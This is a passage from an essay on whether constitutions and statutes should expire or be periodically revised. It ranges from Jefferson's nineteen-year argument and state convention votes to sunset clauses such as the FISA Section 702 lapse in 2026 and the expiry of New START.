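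Stephen Holmes defended inherited constitutions differently in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that voters cannot decide anything until rules settle who may vote and how votes are counted, so a generation that inherits workable rules has more freedom to govern itself. Later majorities also need protection from the present one, which could otherwise cancel elections or silence its critics. This defense is convincing for free speech and regular elections, but less so for each state's equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment can take away without that state's consent. Americans could govern themselves under many other voting rules, and Paine's test would void that guarantee.

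Defenders of constitutional limits often compare a nation to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the comparison fails when citizens sincerely disagree about what rights people have. Ulysses knew his own weakness and bound himself, while a majority that entrenches its view of a disputed right binds the people who disagree, including those not yet born.

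Jed Rubenfeld argued in *Freedom and Time* (2001) that a nation governs itself partly by making commitments and keeping them over generations, just as a person lives freely partly by keeping commitments for years. He rejected the assumption that a people governs itself only by following its present will. His argument depends on the premise that a nation is one continuing agent, which Jefferson denied when he compared successive generations to foreign countries. The calculation from Buffon cannot show which of them is right.

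Conner points out that the Constitution has lasted, as Madison hoped, and has proved resilient. But a constitution that is hard to change may last whether or not each generation approves of it. Its survival also does not show that repeal and amendment were enough, since Americans ended slavery only through a civil war.

### Jefferson's revised proposal of 1816

Jefferson returned to the subject at 73, when Samuel Kercheval asked for his views on a convention to reform Virginia's constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval (1816)*, he still held that the dead have no rights and still used the nineteen-year figure. But he now wanted the constitution to provide "a solemn opportunity" for revision every nineteen or twenty years instead of ending automatically. A generation could amend parts of it and pass on the rest. This change avoids the interregnum in much the same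 way as Condorcet's plan, but it gives up the advantage Jefferson had once claimed for expiry over repeal.

He also sounded more cautious than in 1789. He did not favour frequent and untried changes, and thought people should put up with moderate imperfections because they learn to work around them. But he believed institutions had to keep pace with knowledge and circumstances, and compared a society under its ancestors' rules to a man still wearing the coat that fitted him as a boy. He argued that European kings had refused gradual change and their subjects had turned to violence. Without a peaceful way to revise their constitution, he warned, Virginians too would enter an endless cycle of oppression, rebellion and reform.

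In 1816, when Virginia's constitution was forty years old, Jefferson estimated that two-thirds of the adults of 1776 had died. His own table implies that at least three-quarters had, because half would have died in the first 18 years and 8 months, and at least half of the ageing survivors in the next 18 years and 8 months. At American death rates in 2024, about two-thirds of adults would die within forty years.

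Jefferson thought the main difficulty was finding out what the majority wanted, since few people would travel across a large county to attend a meeting. He proposed dividing the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend in person. Each ward would vote yes or no on a question such as whether to revise the constitution, and the county courts would forward the results. But Virginia had no such wards, and its counties were run by justices who served for life and chose their own successors. Under Jefferson's plan, the wards would elect the justices, so the sitting justices had good reason to oppose it.

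## Constitutions that schedule their own revision

Virginia did not adopt Jefferson's 1816 plan in his lifetime, but other states already had something like it. Their constitutions stay in force, and an elected council or the voters must consider at fixed intervals whether to revise them. This requirement is weaker than the automatic expiry Jefferson proposed in 1789.

### The Councils of Censors

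Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 created a Council of Censors. Every seven years from 1783, voters in each county and in the city of Philadelphia were to elect two censors, who served for up to a year. The censors had to find out whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution, whether taxes were fair and whether officials had carried out the laws. They could summon witnesses and papers, issue public censures, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. If two-thirds of all the censors agreed, they could also call a convention to amend the constitution, but they had to publish the proposed changes at least six months before the people elected delegates. The legislature could not amend the constitution.

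Pennsylvania's only Council of Censors sat in 1783 and 1784. One party in the state already supported the constitution and another wanted to replace it, and both won seats. In January 1784 a narrow majority favoured a second legislative chamber, a single governor with a veto and more secure tenure for judges, but it fell well short of the two-thirds needed to call a convention. By the summer, after absences and a by-election, the constitution's defenders had the majority, and they voted against a convention.

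*The Federalist* No. 50 (1788), which historians usually attribute to Madison, used Pennsylvania's Council of Censors as evidence against scheduled reviews. The most active censors had led the state's two parties, and several had sat in the legislature or the executive during the years under review. The censors split into the same two groups on every question, however minor. The essay also argued that no interval would work well. Frequent reviews would have censors judging recent quarrels in which they had taken part, while rare ones would hardly deter officials and would let abuses take root in the meantime.

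The council's rules made the deadlock more likely. Each county had two censors regardless of population, so censors representing a minority of Pennsylvanians could block a convention. In 1789 the legislature called a convention without constitutional authority. The constitution of 1790 abolished the council a few weeks before voters were due to elect a second council.

Vermont copied Pennsylvania's Council of Censors in 1777 and kept it for more than ninety years. Its voters elected thirteen censors statewide, and members of the legislature and the governor's council could not serve, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest in Pennsylvania's version. Thirteen councils met between 1785 and 1869, and ten of them called conventions. But each town sent one delegate to the convention regardless of population, and several conventions rejected everything the censors had proposed. The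 council of 1792 recommended a senate, but Vermont did not get one until 1836. The last council proposed letting the legislature initiate amendments, and a convention in 1870 agreed and abolished the censors. The legislature could propose amendments only once every ten years.

### The automatic convention question

Under New Hampshire's constitution of 1792, voters in the towns, rather than a council, voted every seven years on whether to revise the constitution. An automatic convention question like this reaches the ballot without a decision by the legislature. Fourteen states now have one, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*. The question goes on the ballot every ten years in Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, every sixteen in Michigan, and every twenty in Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma.

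If voters approve a convention, they later elect delegates to draft either a new constitution or amendments. Voters then accept or reject the draft. The existing constitution therefore survives if voters refuse a convention, the delegates cannot agree, or voters reject the draft.

Rhode Island's voters were the last to approve a state convention through an automatic ballot question, in 1984. The delegates put fourteen amendments on the ballot in 1986, and voters accepted eight. States have held more than thirty such votes since then, and none has led to a convention. New York's voters rejected a convention by more than four to one in 2017, and Alaska's by more than two to one in 2022. Voters in Missouri and New Hampshire also rejected one in 2022, as did Rhode Island's in 2024.

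A call for a constitutional convention can fail even when most people who answer the question vote yes. Some constitutions require a majority of everyone who takes part in the election, so a voter who skips the question in effect votes no. Alaska narrowly voted yes in 1970, according to the State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, but the state's supreme court ordered a new vote because it found the words introducing the question on the ballot, "As required by the Constitution", misleading. Two years later almost two-thirds voted no.

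| Vote | Yes, among those who answered | Why no convention followed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1942 | 53% | The rule required a majority of all voters in the election |
| Michigan, 1958 | 57% | The same rule |
| Alaska, 1970 | 50.3% | A court ordered a new vote because of the ballot wording |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 51% | Officials and the courts counted blank ballots against the proposal |
| Maryland, 2010 | 54% | The rule required a majority of all voters in the election |

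Legislators can also ignore the device, because they usually have to arrange the election of delegates and pay for the convention. Iowa's voters approved a convention in 1920, but the legislature never arranged one, which the State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse (2014) lists as a "notable abuse". Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every twenty years, yet officials have not held one since 1970, when about three-quarters of voters said no. The Clearinghouse's *State Color Code* page lists the next vote for 6 April 2027. The Clearinghouse finds that clauses written in the past hundred years tend to be longer, partly because their drafters had learned to leave legislators less discretion.

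### Michigan's votes

Michigan's constitution of 1850 introduced a vote every sixteen years on whether to call a constitutional convention. At the first such vote, in 1866, voters approved a convention by three to one. They then rejected the constitution that the convention wrote, by 110,582 votes to 71,733, according to *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* (2026) by the Citizens Research Council, a nonpartisan research organization in the state.

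After 1866, the requirement for a majority of all voters in the election became the main obstacle. Six times between 1892 and 1958, the proposal failed even though most people who answered the question voted yes. Some of these votes were automatic, and the legislature had called the others. In 1958, 821,282 people voted yes and 608,365 voted no, but 2,341,829 people had voted in the election, so the proposal needed about 1,171,000 yes votes. Because 39 per cent of voters skipped the question, nearly 82 per cent of the rest would have had to vote yes for it to pass.

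Civic organizations got round the rule by collecting signatures for an amendment that required only a majority of those who answered the question. Voters approved this "gateway amendment" in 1960. In April 1961 they approved a convention by 596,433 to 573,012, a result that would have failed under the old rule. The convention's 144 delegates, elected by party from the state's legislative districts, worked from October 1961 to August 1962. Voters adopted the delegates' constitution by 810,860 to 803,436, a margin of less than half a percentage point, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963* (1963).

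Lupher's *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026?* lists the state's problems before that vote: a recession that strained the budget, a fractured court system, too many departments and a legislature whose seats, like Old Sarum's, did not match the population. The gateway amendment bypassed the legislature but did not remove the imbalance, because convention delegates came from the same unequal districts.

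The 1963 constitution kept the sixteen-year cycle and the easier voting rule. Even so, only 23 per cent voted for a convention in 1978, 28 per cent in 1994 and 33 per cent in 2010, according to the Citizens Research Council's *General Revision of the Michigan Constitution* (2026). Voters rejected a convention again on 3 November 2026. *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails* (Dailey, 2026) reports that the Associated Press called the result that evening, when 15 per cent of votes had been counted and 75.5 per cent of those were "no". State officials certified the election on 23 November, and the next automatic vote will be in 2042.

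Michigan has held ten automatic votes since 1866. Only one led to a convention, and voters rejected the constitution it proposed. The 1958 vote had an indirect effect, because the yes majority showed reformers that the voting rule was the obstacle and that they had enough support to change it.

### Why voters refuse

Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan, which take opposite sides on abortion, both urged a no vote on the 2026 proposal for a constitutional convention. Labour, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million against the proposal, according to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*. They argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing the right to abortion that voters had added in 2022. The state Chamber of Commerce warned of years of uncertainty.

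Cost is the weaker of these arguments. The Citizens Research Council estimated that a convention and its three elections might cost $50 to $60 million, or about $5 or $6 per resident, once in sixteen years. The fear of an open agenda is more serious, because the 148 elected delegates could have rewritten any part of the constitution within the limits of federal law and taken as long as they liked. In 2010 each party feared that the other would control the convention, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*.

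Ratification limits this danger but does not always remove it, as Rhode Island's 1986 convention showed. The delegates proposed a strict amendment against abortion, which voters rejected by about two to one. But the delegates also added a sentence to a broader civil rights measure, declaring that the section created no right to abortion, and voters approved that measure. Voters are more likely to catch an unpopular change when it stands alone on the ballot than when delegates attach it to something popular.

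Right to Life also opposed a convention, even though one might have removed the abortion amendment it had fought in 2022. This may be partly because large organizations have a safer way to change the constitution. They can collect several hundred thousand signatures for a single amendment, which lets them choose the subject, the wording and the year. They would control none of these at a convention. When Michigan's voters refused a convention in 2026, they also passed an initiative that banned political spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors. They have adopted 45 of the 98 amendments proposed to the 1963 constitution.

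New Hampshire is the best evidence that allowing single amendments reduces the demand for conventions. Until 1964 its legislature could not propose amendments, so a convention was the only way to change the constitution, and voters called one about once a decade in the first half of the twentieth century. Since the legislature gained that power, the state has held only two more, in 1974 and 1984. But other things also changed over those years, and Michigan's voters called a convention in 1961 despite having adopted 66 amendments to their existing constitution. Single amendments may satisfy most demands for change without fixing problems that affect the whole structure of government. They also favour people who can afford a signature campaign or have allies in the legislature.

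Voters have very little information when they decide whether to call a convention, because the delegates have not been elected and their proposals have not been written. Many skip the question, as 39 per cent did in Michigan in 1958. Others follow an organization they trust, which is a sensible way to decide without studying the whole constitution. But in 2026 organizations that disagree on most issues gave the same advice, and each had its own reasons to prefer a process it could control.

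### What a "no" vote means

A vote against a convention is much better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on. Everyone gets the same question on a known date, voters can object by marking a ballot, and a majority can force a convention. In Michigan in 2010, nearly three million people voted on the question, and two-thirds voted against a convention. They knew they could still amend the constitution one clause at a time. On this view, voters have repeatedly given the informed renewal that Jefferson wanted from each generation.

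A vote on whether to call a convention lets voters judge the constitution only as a whole, against an unknown alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want to change how the state chooses its judges, but half of them are more worried about losing some other clause. Only 30 per cent then vote for a convention, and the method of choosing judges stays in place even though most voters want to change it.

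Voters may also prefer an arrangement simply because it already exists. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found this preference in experiments where people chose among investments, jobs and other options. Participants chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement. But these were mostly hypothetical choices by individuals, and it is hard to tell how much of a vote against a convention comes from this bias.

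Uncertainty can produce the same result without any bias, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose a new constitution would make 60 of 100 voters better off by one unit each and the other 40 worse off by one unit. Forty of the winners know in advance that they will gain. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each of these 60 therefore expects to lose a third of a unit on average:

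(20 × 1 − 40 × 1)/60 = −⅓.

They vote no, and the proposal fails by 60 to 40. If the state had adopted the new constitution anyway, everyone would have found out how it affected them, and voters would have kept it by 60 to 40. A majority can support whichever constitution it already lives under, even when every voter reasons correctly. So the votes in Michigan are good evidence that people did not want to risk a convention, but much weaker evidence that they would reject a better constitution if they could see one.

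### Writing the proposals first

Florida reverses the order. Its 1968 constitution requires a commission to meet every twenty years, study the whole constitution and send amendments straight to the ballot, so voters judge actual proposals. They rejected all eight in 1978 and accepted eight of nine in 1998. In 2018, after the courts removed one proposal, they accepted the remaining seven. A commission that meets automatically does not guarantee change, but Florida's has put far more revisions into effect since 1986 than all fourteen automatic convention questions combined.

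Florida's Constitution Revision Commission gives more power to people already in office. The governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint 33 of its 37 members, the chief justice appoints three, and the attorney general holds the remaining seat. The commission can also combine unrelated subjects in one amendment, as it did in 2018 with bans on offshore drilling and indoor vaping. Legislators then proposed to abolish the commission. About 54 per cent of voters agreed in 2022, but Florida requires 60 per cent for an amendment, so the commission survived.

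A state could keep starting each scheduled revision automatically and let voters elect the drafters, as Condorcet planned for France in 1793. It could also require a separate vote on each subject, which would reduce the fear of an open agenda. Organized groups would still try to get their candidates elected.

### National constitutions and how long they last

Two Polish constitutions provided for their own periodic revision. The constitution of 3 May 1791 called for a special parliament to revise it every twenty-five years, but a Russian invasion overthrew it the following year. The constitution of 1921 also provided for revision at least every twenty-five years. For these revisions, the two chambers would sit together and decide by a simple majority, whereas an ordinary amendment needed two-thirds. Józef Piłsudski seized power in 1926, and his followers replaced the constitution in 1935,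 eleven years before the first scheduled revision.

The Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific country of four island states, has held several constitutional conventions. Its constitution requires Congress to ask voters at least every ten years whether to hold one, and a simple majority of those who answer is enough to call it. The conventions have led to little change because an amendment needs three-quarters of the votes in at least three of the four states. Voters accepted only a few of the proposals from the 1990 convention.

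Few national constitutions last long enough to go through many scheduled revisions. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 935 constitutions adopted since 1789. They counted a constitution as ended when another replaced it or the government suspended it. They put the typical lifespan at nineteen years, the same length Jefferson gave a generation. Their related article, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, estimates that only 19 per cent last fifty years and that about 7 per cent last less than two.

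A constant risk of 3.6 per cent a year would give similar figures, with 7 per cent gone in two years, half in nineteen and 84 per cent in fifty. But the risk varies widely between countries. The average lifespan was about 32 years in western Europe, twelve in Latin America and ten in Africa.

The match with Jefferson's number is a coincidence. He derived his term from adult death rates, while many national constitutions end because of a coup, a lost war or a change of regime. Those that end early have usually not been peacefully reviewed by a new generation.

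Elkins and his colleagues found that shocks such as these raise the risk of replacement, but that a constitution's design also matters. Constitutions last longer when more groups take part in making them, when they are more detailed and when they are easier to amend, at least up to a point. Groups that helped to write a constitution have a reason to defend it, detail settles disputes in advance, and amendment lets people fix a problem without replacing the whole constitution. India's constitution of 1950 fits all three findings. The US Constitution is short and very hard to amend, but the researchers suggest that it has survived partly because judges have reinterpreted it.

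These are correlations, and a country that is already peaceful may find it easier to write an inclusive constitution and keep it. The evidence on whether it is good for a constitution to last has the same problem. Countries with long-lived constitutions tend to be richer, more democratic and more stable, but wealth and stability also help constitutions last. The researchers think endurance probably brings some benefits, since people can plan around settled rules and become attached to them, much as Madison expected. They also accept that some constitutions should be replaced, because a constitution can last by protecting the people it favours.

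A country that often amends its constitution may keep the same document for a century while replacing much of its content, so the document's age is a poor measure of entrenchment. A better measure is whether people can still change the provisions that protect those in power, such as the rules for drawing districts and making amendments. In Michigan, citizens had to use an initiative to change one of those rules before the 1961 convention could meet.

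## Laws that lapse unless they are renewed

A sunset clause ends an ordinary statute, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas Michigan's constitution stays in force if voters refuse a convention. An early example is the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. It expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term. The date suited Adams's Federalist party because, if it lost the election, Jefferson's supporters could not use the Act against it.

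### From drafting to expiry

The drafters of a sunset clause choose a date and what will end on it, which can be a whole body of law, a single prohibition, or only Congress's guidance on how much to spend on a programme. Once a prohibition ends, people are free to do what it forbade, but a programme may continue unchanged after its spending guidance ends.

Drafters also have to decide what happens to acts done and rights acquired while the law was in force. The Sedition Act let prosecutors bring cases after it expired for offences committed before then. A general federal statute now preserves penalties already incurred under a temporary law when it expires, unless that law provides otherwise. Transition clauses can also keep permits, contracts or court orders valid until their own end dates. These clauses partly address Madison's fear that expiring laws would throw property into confusion,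 but they can also keep a law operating long after it has nominally ended.

Renewing a law normally requires a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, just as passing a new one does. Supporters often propose a "clean" renewal, which changes only the expiration date, while critics demand amendments in exchange for their votes. Either side may try to attach its version to a bill that Congress has to pass. If time runs out, Congress can extend the law for a few days or months. This postpones the decision and gives legislators who are holding out another deadline to use as leverage.

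Congress can also revive a law after it has lapsed and backdate the revival. More than fifty tax breaks expired at the end of 2013. Congress renewed them in December 2014 with effect from January, and they expired again on 31 December, less than two weeks after the president signed the bill. Many of these breaks were meant to change what firms did, but for almost all of 2014 firms had to guess whether the breaks would apply that year. Backdating is common but not certain. The tax credit for research spending lapsed in mid-1995, and when Congress restored it a year later, it did not backdate the credit to cover the gap. The more confident people are that Congress will revive a law, the more they can ignore its expiry date.

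### What an expiry date is meant to achieve

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is an influential analysis of these laws. An expiry date shifts the burden of action to a law's supporters. It also spreads out the work of legislating, because supporters have to find the votes again at each deadline instead of only once, as with a permanent law.

Gersen thought temporary laws were most useful against newly recognized risks. Legislators responding to a new threat know little about it and may overreact, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since. He argued that in such cases they should favour temporary laws by default.

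An expiry date can also win over doubters. Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed law is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 12 units of harm. Over twenty years she expects a permanent law to cost 20 units, so she votes no. If the law expires after five years and Congress renews it only if it has worked, she expects to lose 5 units during the trial and gain 75 over the following fifteen years. But Congress might renew the law even if it does harm. If the chance of that is *p*, her expected gain is

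70 − 90*p*,

and she should vote yes only if she puts *p* below about 78 per cent. A sunset clause is therefore a real concession to doubters only if a bad law has a fair chance of ending. If they overestimate that chance, the clause helps its sponsors to pass a permanent law under another name.

Temporary laws also shift some power from the legislature that passes them to later ones, which can set new terms without first having to repeal the old law. Later legislatures gain leverage over the executive too, because an agency that needs its powers renewed has a reason to answer questions about how it has used them.

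The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar was more critical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). She argued that repeated expiry lets legislators extract support from interest groups, which must lobby and donate each time their tax break comes up for renewal. Suppose a credit is worth 100 a year to an industry that discounts the future at 5 per cent. If the industry were sure that a permanent credit would last, it would value the credit at 2,000, and legislators could demand a large payment at once. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, the nominally permanent credit is worth only 600. Ten annual renewals are worth 772, so legislators who expect to stay in office for a decade could collect more by selling the credit one year at a time.

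The research credit partly fits this account. Congress created it in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times instead of making it permanent, even though both parties supported it. But short extensions also appeared to cost less in the budget, which is a simpler motive. Congress made the credit permanent in 2015, which legislators would have had little reason to do if they valued it mainly as a source of donations.

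### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had approved the weapons ban by 216 votes to 214, so even a small concession to doubters mattered. The sponsors included an expiry date and let people keep and sell weapons and magazines they already owned lawfully.

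The history of the assault weapons ban shows unusually clearly how much the default matters, because inaction by a single chamber first kept the ban in force and later let it expire. In March 1996 a new House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the whole bill, which failed by 90 votes to 8. Police organizations and most Democrats wanted renewal, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign it, but House leaders never scheduled a vote.

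Ten years of evidence was too weak to settle the matter. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), Christopher Koper, Daniel Woods and Jeffrey Roth found that criminals had used the banned weapons in about 2 per cent of gun crimes before 1994, and in no more than 8 per cent on any estimate. That share fell by between 17 and 72 per cent in the cities they studied. But large magazines remained plentiful because the law had exempted existing ones, a concession that helped it pass. This made the trial much less informative, and the researchers thought it too early for a firm verdict. They expected a renewed ban to have a small effect on gun violence at best.

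### The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003

The sponsors of Bush's 2001 tax cuts gave them an end date to get round a Senate rule, not to test them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote, but certain budget bills need only a simple majority. Senators can object to such a bill if it adds to the deficit beyond the period it covers, about ten years in this case, so the sponsors made the cuts expire at the end of 2010. The final version passed the Senate with 58 votes. A second round of cuts, in 2003, passed only when Vice President Dick Cheney broke a tie.

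The expiry date had a strange effect on the estate tax. The 2001 Act reduced the tax in stages and abolished it for people who died in 2010, but the tax was due to return under the old rules in 2011. In December 2010 Congress restored it, backdated to the start of that year. Because families had already settled some affairs while there was no tax, Congress let the executors of people who died in 2010 choose whether the tax applied.

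By 2010 the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They wanted to keep the tax cuts for most households and end them for incomes above $250,000, but a Senate bill to do so won only 53 of the 60 votes it needed. If nothing passed, taxes would rise for nearly everyone in a weak economy. President Barack Obama and the Republicans agreed to extend all the cuts for two years.

The cuts did expire briefly at the end of 2012. On New Year's Day Congress voted to make them permanent except on high incomes, with the top rate returning to 39.6 per cent for couples earning more than $450,000. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, estimated that 82 per cent of the cuts survived. Because the vote came after the cuts had expired, Republicans who had sworn never to raise taxes could describe it as a tax cut.

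Almost everyone wanted to renew most of the cuts, so the dispute was over those for high earners. Defenders of those cuts could hold out because their opponents were more afraid of letting the whole package expire. The deadline forced Congress to decide on the whole package, and for a decade it protected the cuts for high earners. Congress used the same budget device for another set of tax cuts in 2017 and made most of those permanent in 2025, before they expired.

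### Foreign surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed American agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from communications companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date and had renewed it at every deadline since, although critics in both parties wanted to require warrants.

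Renewal did bring some changes. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's own approval procedures for searches into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law does not explain the whole drop, since the FBI had already adopted the procedures, but an agency that must soon ask for its powers again has good reason to improve its practices.

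The next deadline was 20 April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Donald Trump had demanded, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, with tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a new requirement that the FBI give written statements for searches about Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to consider the bill, which frustrated some House Republicans (The Washington Times, 2026). Both chambers instead passed a second extension, by 261 to 111 in the House, which moved the deadline to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

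The third attempt to extend Section 702 of FISA failed. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate on 5 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected another extension by 198 to 218 on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

Democratic anger over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence best explains why the House rejected an extension of the FISA 702 surveillance authority in June, after easily passing a similar one in April. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that even Democrats who strongly supported the programme refused to extend it after Trump chose Pulte, a housing official and political ally. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Trump would have to reverse the choice before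 negotiations could resume. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, some of them over privacy. Had they voted yes, the extension would have passed by 217 to 199. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Both disputes probably lost votes for the extension.

Some critics welcomed the lapse, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that preferred having no Section 702 to having one without a warrant requirement (McKinney, 2026, *Victory! 702 has Expired!*).

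Yet the surveillance continued, because a transition clause keeps any order or directive issued under the section in force until it expires. Lawmakers say a special intelligence court approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that companies would stop cooperating because they had lost their protection from lawsuits. That is less likely because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the transition clause also preserves this protection and the court can still order companies to comply. In 2008, when a predecessor of Section 702 had lapsed, the same court ruled that it could enforce directives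 issued under the old law.

Once the court's approval runs out, the government will generally have to apply for a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, so separate orders could hardly replace the programme. In June two Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

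The current argument is over which Congress should decide. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, wants the outgoing Congress to renew it, because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next one does. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress has used that route before, in the defence act for 2024, which was one of the laws that set the earlier expiry date of 19 April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). More than 25 civil society groups object that attaching the renewal would avoid proper debate. At the start of December 2026, Congress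 had not restored Section 702.

Himes's haste supports Gersen's point about later legislatures. The expiry date gave the incoming majority power over the programme, and the programme's supporters are trying to act before that majority can use it. Their warnings about losing Section 702 are still untested, because collection never stopped.

### Expired authorizations that still receive money

Congress often sets an expiry date on its authorization of appropriations, the law that guides its spending committees on how much money to provide for a programme. A separate law with no end date usually establishes the programme, and annual spending bills fund it. House and Senate rules may restrict spending without a current authorization, but members often waive them.

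In its latest count, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office found 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion of spending in 2026. Another 308 were due to expire before the fiscal year ended.

About 44 per cent of expired authorizations had lapsed more than ten years earlier, according to Executive Gov's report of Congressional Budget Office figures for 2022. The authorization for veterans' health care, one of the largest programmes in recent lists, expired in 1998. The problem has not shrunk much. The budget office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* linked 428 expired authorizations to $510 billion. For 2024, *zombie programs and a 500 billion oversight failure*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower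 spending, gives 491 and $516 billion.

Congress still votes on funding for these programmes every year, but it votes on hundreds of them at once, usually under pressure to keep the government open, and rarely reconsiders the terms of any one programme. Some programmes covered by the other 935 authorizations on the 2026 list may have ended, though the office warns that it may not have found all the relevant spending.

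### How often Congress renews expiring laws

The budget office's list leaves out authorizations that Congress renewed on time, so it can't show a renewal rate. Systematic figures on how often sunset clauses lead to renewal are scarce. A complete count exists for one well-known statute, the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which lapsed in 2020. All sixteen therefore stayed in force past the first deadline, when supporters could still point to a recent attack. This small sample comes from a field where legislators especially fear blame, so it would be unwise to generalize from it to farm subsidies or gun laws.

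*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, is the best large study. It tracked spending on every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003, whether or not the programme had an expiry date. It found that Congress regularly cut and ended programmes, contrary to the common view that they never die, and was more likely to do so as its party balance moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. If this holds for expiring laws too, an expiry date should matter most when it falls after control of Congress has changed, as Section 702's supporters evidently expect.

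### New START and the loss of a protection

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it only once, for up to five more. They did so in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. They needed a new agreement to keep the limits beyond 5 February 2026.

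In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments never made a formal agreement, and the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They also mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on.

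Six months later there were no talks. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, in the Russian state outlet Sputnik), but such a general statement does not limit any country's warheads.

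When a treaty expires automatically, two governments can lose limits that both value. Suppose the old limits are worth 10 to one side and a better treaty would be worth 15. If that side refuses to continue the old limits, it gets either the better treaty or nothing, so refusing makes sense if the chance of getting the better treaty is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent will let the limits go, but if the true chance is 20 per cent, it has given up limits worth 10 for a chance worth only 3. Either side can make this mistake, and the limits end if one does. Madison's warning about obstacles to renewal applies even more strongly to a treaty, because no majority can renew it if the other party refuses.

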